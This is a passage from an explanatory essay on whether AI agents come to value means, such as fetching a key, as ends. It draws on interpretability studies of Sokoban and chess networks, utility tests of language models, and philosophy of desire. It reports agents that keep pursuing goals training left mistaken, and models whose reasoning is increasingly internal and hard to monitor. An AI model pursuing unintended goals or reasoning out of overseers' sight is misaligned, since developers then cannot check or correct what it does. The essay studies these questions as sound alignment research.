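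An agent that learns to plan can still use stored values. *Been There, Done That* (2018) describes a recurrent network with an added memory of past episodes. The network learned to plan from remembered episodes, and used this strategy alongside the model-free and model-based strategies it had learned for recent experience. People also combine planning with stored values, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites evidence that they rely less on planning when they have to hold other things in working memory. This somewhat supports the view that greater capacity leads to more planning, at least within one kind of agent.

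### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Researchers have to look at a network's internal activity to find out whether it plans. Several groups have done this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) studied a recurrent network trained on 250 million steps of the game, with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. Planning is commonly defined as searching a world model, but the network had no built-in one, so they used a different definition. Under theirs, a planning agent must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

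The researchers first used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's activity, to look for plans. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed for these predictions. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

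The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to revise some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the plans in its activity became more accurate.

The strongest evidence came from changing the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then altered the agent's internal activity to represent the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route. For comparison, they made similar changes using probes with random settings.

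| Change | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore acted on its internal plans. During training, it began to benefit from extra thinking time only once these plans had become reasonably accurate.

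FAR.AI, a research organisation, found similar plans in its own Sokoban network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its activity. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before pushing a box. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's weights encode how each action changes a position, so they act as part of a world model. The network uses these weights to extend a route square by square, and negative values at obstacles mark where a route can't go.

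A network like this computes its route from the current board. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent adapting its plan when walls appear or disappear. But the value of each target is still stored in the weights. If targets stopped giving reward after training and the board looked the same, the network would keep planning routes to them. Internal planning helps the agent adapt to changed routes, but it helps with changed rewards only if the agent can see the change.

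Sokoban also suits this kind of planning, because everything is visible and each move affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues report some evidence from a simple version of Pac-Man as well, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they examined the internals of Leela Chess Zero's network to test for look-ahead, a narrower ability than planning as Bush and colleagues define it. Look-ahead requires the network to represent good future moves and use them to choose the current one.

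The researchers chose puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without considering later moves. The network handles each square separately, so they could replace its activity for one square with activity from a slightly different position. This had an unusually large effect on the current move when they did it for the square where the player would move a piece on their following turn. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

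*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looks depends strongly on the position.

An agent can work out the right answer and still act on a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's chess network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network's final choice was different. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same look-ahead criteria.

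The look-ahead was working in the forgotten puzzles too, since Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on them. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network also estimated higher winning chances after the correct move than after the move it chose. Most of the correct moves sacrificed a piece, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which suits most positions but not these. When they steered the network's activity away from that preference, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

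This preference is a stored policy of the kind that distillation produces, and it overrides a computed answer. For safety, one would want the reverse. Removing the late layers would be a poor remedy, because the network's rating rises from 1,670 after the fourteenth layer to 2,268 after the last. A separate search does help, since according to Sandmann and colleagues, the search that generates the network's training targets would put almost all its weight on the correct move.

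More capable networks may therefore plan more without getting better at using planning to override their stored values. Counting how many networks plan internally doesn't measure this ability.

### Whether language models value means as means

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models value some states because of what they lead to. They showed each model many pairs of states of the world and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and converted the answers into a utility for each state, a number that reflects how strongly the model prefers it.

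They wrote 20 small scenarios for this test, each with two starting states and two possible outcomes, and then looked for rewards for the two outcomes that would explain all four utilities. Suppose working hard gives a 70% chance of promotion and not working hard gives a 20% chance. If a model's utilities are 10 for promotion and 0 for no promotion, the starting states should have utilities of 7 and 2. The last column of the table gives the least-squares fit when the two chances are swapped, so that hard work makes promotion less likely.

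| State | Model's utility | Best fit with realistic chances | Best fit with reversed chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 7 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Doesn't work hard | 2 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Promotion | 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| No promotion | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

Mazeika and colleagues call the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. It was substantially lower in more capable models, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The loss stayed high when the chances were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely. They conclude that larger models value intermediate states in a way consistent with treating them as means to an end.

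The comparison with unrealistic chances shows that the good fit is not automatic, but stored values would produce the same pattern. A model that had learned from its training text that hard work is worth 7, but not why, would fit the realistic chances perfectly and the reversed ones badly. Larger models have learned more about what usually leads to what, so their stored values should also fit better. The result is good evidence that models' stored values become more accurate with scale, but it doesn't settle whether models recompute them.

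A revaluation test could distinguish the two. Researchers could tell a model that managers at one company promote only people who don't work hard, and ask again. A model that works out the value of hard work from its consequences should lower that value for the company, while a model with only a stored value should keep it at 7.

The test also measures what models answer, not what they do. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the answers changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long stretches of programming text. They could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. To get closer to behaviour, they asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

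But the models were only answering a question when they named a painting, and they didn't have to give anything up for it. Schmied and colleagues' button-pressing models often reasoned correctly and then acted greedily, so a model can describe a means correctly and still misuse it. A questionnaire can show that a model's stated values are consistent, but testing whether the model drops a useless means requires a task in which the means stops being useful, as when Arghal and colleagues removed the locked door and left the key.

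### Hard problems without visible reasoning

Many current language models reason at length before they act. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw its first convincing results from training models to form their own chains of thought, and describes such models as a fast-growing part of the economy three years later. A model that writes out why it needs a key may notice that it doesn't need one. However, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

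A model that answers without writing any steps may have recalled a stored answer or worked one out internally. It can account for a recent change only if it worked the answer out, and an observer can't tell from one correct answer which it did.

Experiments with smaller models found evidence both for and against the idea that more capable agents rely less on stored values. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares questions that need one stored fact with questions that need two. Every model could give a person's year of birth with at least 99.1% accuracy. When the models had to identify a second person and then use that person's year of birth, without writing down the intermediate step, most did little better than guessing. Only the largest, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of text, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the question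 followed 500 tokens of background text.

The stored facts can also be hard to apply in new ways. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites a finding that models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A".

Internal planning seems to increase with model size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning if it internally represents a word it is going to write, and this representation causes the word and shapes the text before it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to choose "an" rather than "a". Larger models did this better. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

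Finding a plan in a model's activity also doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes detected information suited to planning in three families of models, and more of it in larger models. Whether that information affected the output depended on the model's size and design.

Changing a familiar problem slightly can help show whether a model recalls its answer or computes it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changed the numbers in problems and had models answer without written reasoning. The models still gave the old problem's answer about 30% of the time, which suggests that they were recalling it. The paper concludes that the models mostly recomputed their answers, although an answer that differs from the old one can also be wrong. When the models could write out new reasoning, in most languages the share of old answers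 fell below 25% for the smaller models and below 20% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

In that experiment, visible reasoning helped models override stored answers, and it helped the largest model most, but it didn't eliminate the old answers. The models in all these experiments are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may do much more of their planning internally. If one of those leading models fetches a key without visible reasoning, an observer would have to change what the key opens to find out whether the model had checked.

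## Terminal value or mere inertia

An agent that keeps fetching the key after the prize has gone may want the key for its own sake, or it may only be slow to change. Researchers can agree about everything such an agent does and still disagree about whether the key has become an end, because they mean different things by "terminal". Three questions bring out most of the differences:

1. Does the pursuit stop when the agent learns that the means no longer works?
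2. Does the agent find new routes to the means when the usual one fails?
3. Does the pursuit outlast further learning?

If the answers are no, yes and yes, almost everyone would call the means an end. For most states that learning produces, the answers are less clear-cut.

### Values that depend on beliefs

In the 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes the two by whether they change when beliefs about consequences change. In one example, someone's sister has pneumonia, with a 90% chance of living if she gets penicillin and a 30% chance if she doesn't. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Suppose the person then comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, and the two chances swap. Giving penicillin is now the worse choice, although the person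 cares about the sister as much as before.

Yudkowsky thinks people lose sight of the distinction between terminal and instrumental values mainly in abstract discussions. They may suppose, for example, that an agent designed only to spread its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating. By the same reasoning, people would need a terminal value for opening car doors to get into their cars. But Yudkowsky fears that the human brain doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of value, and suspects that people don't store the full history of how they came to value things. The distinction can therefore be hard to find in a real mind, even if it is clear in theory.

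An agent can also stop pursuing an end because something else outweighs it. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 3 for the key itself. Once the prize is gone, it takes the side door for a reward of 5 and leaves the key alone, but the key is still worth 3 to it. The test is whether the key keeps any worth to the agent after it has stopped leading to anything.

Something can be both a means and an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If he started sleeping soundly however the child did, he would lose only the second reason.

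Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* adds that terminal value belongs to a single event, while instrumental value depends on what follows. Adding up instrumental values can therefore count the same thing several times. In our corridor, the values of the start, the key and the door add up to 27.1, although the only prize is worth 10.

### Constraints that come with a means

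*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes a difference between terminal and instrumental goals that exists even while the means still works. In its example, someone's only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, it doesn't matter to them if the oven melts. But while they are still fetching cocoa powder, it matters a great deal if the oven melts or the eggs break, because the cake needs both. An instrumental goal thus comes with unstated constraints against spoiling the other things the end requires.

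An agent that wants the key only to open the door has a reason not to break the lock, while the lock is irrelevant to an agent that wants the key for its own sake. Whether a stored value of 9 for the key reflects this constraint depends on what the agent can represent and what it has experienced. If its states include the condition of the lock, and it has carried keys to broken locks before, it will have learned that a key is worth nothing there. If it has only seen working locks, it may store 9 whether or not the lock is broken. A stored value can therefore fail to reflect the constraints of an instrumental goal even while the prize is still available.

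Wentworth and Lorell would like to build AI systems whose goals are all of the constrained kind, with no terminal goal at the top. They compare such a system to a chef in a shared kitchen, who keeps the counters clear and puts the eggs where colleagues will find them. They hope that much the same constraints protect most goals, so that a system could respect those constraints without knowing which goal it serves.

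Max Harms, another alignment researcher, objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. An agent can check whether an errand harms its end only if it has an end. Harms later agreed that restricting every errand to small, local and reversible changes is another possibility. That would not require a terminal goal, but nobody has yet shown that one set of restrictions protects most goals. Wentworth and Lorell leave this as a research problem.

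### Strategies that others come to depend on

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the distinction describes real minds, and compares values to genes. Plants seldom change their genes for chlorophyll, and newer genes evolve to work with them. Someone could call the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and correctly predict that other genes will evolve to work with them. But the chlorophyll genes are hard to replace only because so many other genes now depend on them.

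Ngo thinks human values grow in a similar way. People begin with a few values and develop strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become fixed, and people build later ones on them. On this view, we can describe a person's goals by which have power over others and how easily each could be replaced, without dividing them into means and ends. Ngo also suggests that an agent can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, much as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture.

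This plausibly explains why some means are hard to give up. If an agent has learned ten skills that all begin with fetching the key, it can't stop valuing the key without disrupting all ten. But the comparison with genes fits a useful key better than a useless one, because plants keep their chlorophyll genes when they still need chlorophyll to live.

Hardening also doesn't explain everything people come to value. Many people work at a job for decades without learning to love it, and many love an activity the first time they try it. The account also leaves out that some goals can be mistaken. Someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy has made an error if it turns out to be unhealthy, and should stop, while someone who likes the taste hasn't made that error. To describe the difference, we need to know what a goal is for as well as how hard it would be to replace.

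### Pursuit that adapts

The most widely held philosophical theory of desire ties desire to action. In the more sophisticated version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A simpler version leaves out belief, but it implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter.

The reference to belief requires a pursuit to be flexible. An agent meets this requirement if, when its way is blocked, it will take a side passage, climb through a window or ask someone for a spare key. A habit of stepping forward in the corridor does not, because a wall stops it.

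Flexible behavior suggests that an agent is pursuing a goal rather than following a habit, but that goal may still be only a means to something else. Yudkowsky's shopper, who wants the car keys only to buy chocolate, will search the whole house for them. The search is evidence that the keys have become an end in themselves only if it continues after the shopper hears that the chocolate is gone.

Some philosophers think that even flexible pursuit isn't enough for desire. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recounts Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it seems odd to say he wants them on.

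### What further learning removes

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that an unrewarded value can't last in an agent that never stops learning. In his account, people's innate rewards, including social ones such as the approval of someone they admire, train a value function by something like TD learning. Whenever the function predicts a reward and none arrives, learning lowers the prediction. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who has always liked jazz but is now depressed. She puts some on, doesn't enjoy it, turns it off, and learns not to bother while she's depressed.

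Byrnes has a different explanation for means that people seem to value for their own sake. Someone saving for a car may feel good about it from the first week, although the car is years away. According to Byrnes, this is usually because friends and role models approve of it, so each deposit brings a small social reward. In that case, saving is itself rewarded, and we should expect it to lose much of its appeal if everyone stopped approving.

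The argument doesn't apply to an agent whose developers have frozen its weights. Its learning rate is effectively 0, so the key's stored value stays at 9 however many empty rooms the agent finds. Many released systems don't calculate a prediction error, because they receive no reward. Byrnes makes the same distinction between agents that learn continually and agents that train first and act later.

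A frozen agent doesn't necessarily value the key as an end. Freezing preserves everything the agent has learned, including its mistakes about where the walls are, and those mistakes aren't values. The useful question is whether the agent's attachment to the key would survive further training that included empty rooms.

Ordinary training may also end before it has removed a mistaken goal. *What goals will AIs have?* makes this point about a hypothetical future AI system that automates research. Training has only a finite number of steps, and the mistaken goal may rarely conflict with getting high scores. When the two do conflict, the system would score lower than it could have, and training would push it back towards pursuing high scores.

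Suppose a network gives the door a value of 10 even when it can see that the room behind is empty, and each visit to an empty room corrects 10% of the remaining error. If one episode in 1,000 has an empty room and training lasts 5,000 episodes, the network gets about five corrections. If nothing else affects this value, it is still 5.9 at the end, because training stopped before it had removed most of the error.

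In shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, an agent's values are the learned influences on its behaviour that reinforcement has produced. Each influence, called a shard, becomes active in certain situations. The overview *Shard Theory* presents the theory as a research programme for explaining an agent's values by its history of reinforcement. When our agent reaches the prize, reinforcement strengthens whatever computation led it to pick up the key. The sight of a key can then activate the same computation, whether or not the agent predicts a prize.

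On this view, the agent valued keys as soon as the influence formed, so there is no later moment when a means turns into an end. This fits some human cases well. A baker who began selling apple pies to make money may still want to sell them after losing interest in money. It also fits the CoinRun agent, which kept moving right past the place its critic rated highest.

But if every reinforced influence is a value, the word covers both a tendency that would disappear after five empty rooms and one that lasts a lifetime. The three questions then apply again to each shard. Shard theory and Byrnes's account also agree that, as long as learning continues, an influence that leads only to disappointment should weaken.

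### Being treated as a reward

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), develop an account that Timothy Schroeder had proposed ten years earlier. They hold that intrinsic desires are brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to. A state is an intrinsic desire because the brain treats its object as a reward, meaning that the object triggers a certain kind of learning. Their example, as Pober explains, is a beginner learning to dance. If his partner's smile reinforces the step he has just taken, he wants the smile, or something it signifies, such as her approval.

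Our agent gets its reward from the prize, not the key, but the key's stored value of 9 can also drive learning. It raised the value of the side passage that led to the key, much as a reward would have.

The same thing happens in animals. Pober discusses a 1992 experiment in which monkeys got apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine neurons signalled a positive error when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the signal came when the light blinked. Pober treats the light as a cue that predicts the juice, and holds that the monkeys want the juice. By the same reasoning, an agent with a high stored value for the key wants the prize.

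Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with what the brain treats as a reward when it arrives, while Pober identifies it with what the brain expects to be rewarding. In one of Pober's examples, a man buys a kind of chocolate bar that he loved as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it turns out to be far too sweet. Since the bar brought no reward, Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that he didn't really want it. They could add that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that he wanted the bar, and points out that a desire can cause the action only if it comes before the reward.

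Arpaly and Schroeder object that desires, unlike predictions, can't be true or false. This distinction separates a stored value from an end. A stored value of 9 for the key is a prediction, and it is false if the room is empty, whereas a reward for the key isn't a prediction. Neither version of the theory makes the key an end just because its stored value is high, although Pober notes that cues can come to be intrinsically desired.

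On this theory, desires exist only where there is reward-based learning, which awkwardly implies that a frozen AI agent has none, however resourcefully it pursues the key. The theory also has an odd implication in the other direction, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a creature could desire sunny days even if it could neither move nor feel. Anyone who thinks a frozen agent can have ends needs another criterion, such as which outcomes its planner scores as good.

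### Values in the way an agent divides up its options

An agent's values may lie in how it divides up its options, as well as in its reward and stored value. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish family and later became an atheist. She no longer believes that she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values survive in this way of dividing her options and still affect what she eats. If she had asked "spicy or not?" instead, she could have ended up with a different meal.

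An agent in our corridor could keep an old value in the same way. Suppose it has lowered the key's value to 0 but still sorts rooms by whether they contain keys. Two of the rooms without keys appear equally often, one worth 6 and the other worth 0. The agent stores their average of 3 for both, so it takes the side door for 5 and misses the room worth 6. It no longer pursues keys, but its old habit of sorting rooms by them still lowers its reward. Aronowitz applies the argument only to agents with limited computing power, since an ideal agent's choices need not depend on how it groups its options.

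### The answers for each mechanism

The answers to the three questions differ across value estimates, habits, distilled policies and pseudo-rewards. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an agent whose reward includes the key.

| What keeps the agent going for the key | Stops when the agent learns that the key is useless | Finds new routes to the key | Outlasts further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
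| Value estimate | Only after new trips lower it | Yes | Only where the agent never meets the error |
| Habit | No | No | Yes, while the agent repeats it |
| Distilled policy | Only if it can see the change and has learned to respond | Depends on what it learned | Until training includes corrected examples |
| Pseudo-reward, within the skill | No | Yes, if the skill can plan or learn | Yes |
| Pseudo-reward, in the whole agent | Yes, if the higher level has corrected its own values | Yes, while it uses the skill | No |
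| Reward for the key itself | No | Yes | Yes |

A stored value estimate can guide an agent along a new route, while a value-free habit can persist after the reward is gone. The habit seems more like a terminal value if the criterion is persistence, and the stored value does if the criterion is guiding flexible action, but neither is a terminal value in Yudkowsky's sense.

It can also be unclear whether the agent has learned that the key is useless, because only part of it may have learned this. In Keramati and colleagues' simulation, the overtrained animal's planner had the right value for the poisoned food, but its stored values still favoured the lever. Yudkowsky's ideal decision-maker never has this problem, because it works out every choice from a single set of beliefs.

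Distilled policies don't all behave the same way, because distillation is a way of producing a policy and doesn't determine its behavior. A student trained only on corridors with prizes keeps fetching the key after the prize disappears. One also trained on empty rooms may look into the room first, and one trained with walls in many different places may find its way around a new wall.

A pseudo-reward makes the key an end for the skill, but the key can remain a means for the whole agent, so the answers depend on which of the two we ask about. The agent belongs in the last row of the table if designers mix the pseudo-reward into the higher level's values, or if they reward the agent for reaching the key without the compensating deductions used in potential-based shaping.

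Mechanisms can also combine into something closer to a terminal value than any of them is alone. Suppose an agent's planner knows that a key is useless, but a strong habit keeps starting a flexible skill, "fetch the key", which has its own pseudo-reward. The three answers are now no, yes and yes. But the habit starts the skill only in the situations that trigger it. Anywhere else, this agent has no reason to look for keys, while an agent with a reward for the key itself would plan to get one from wherever it was.
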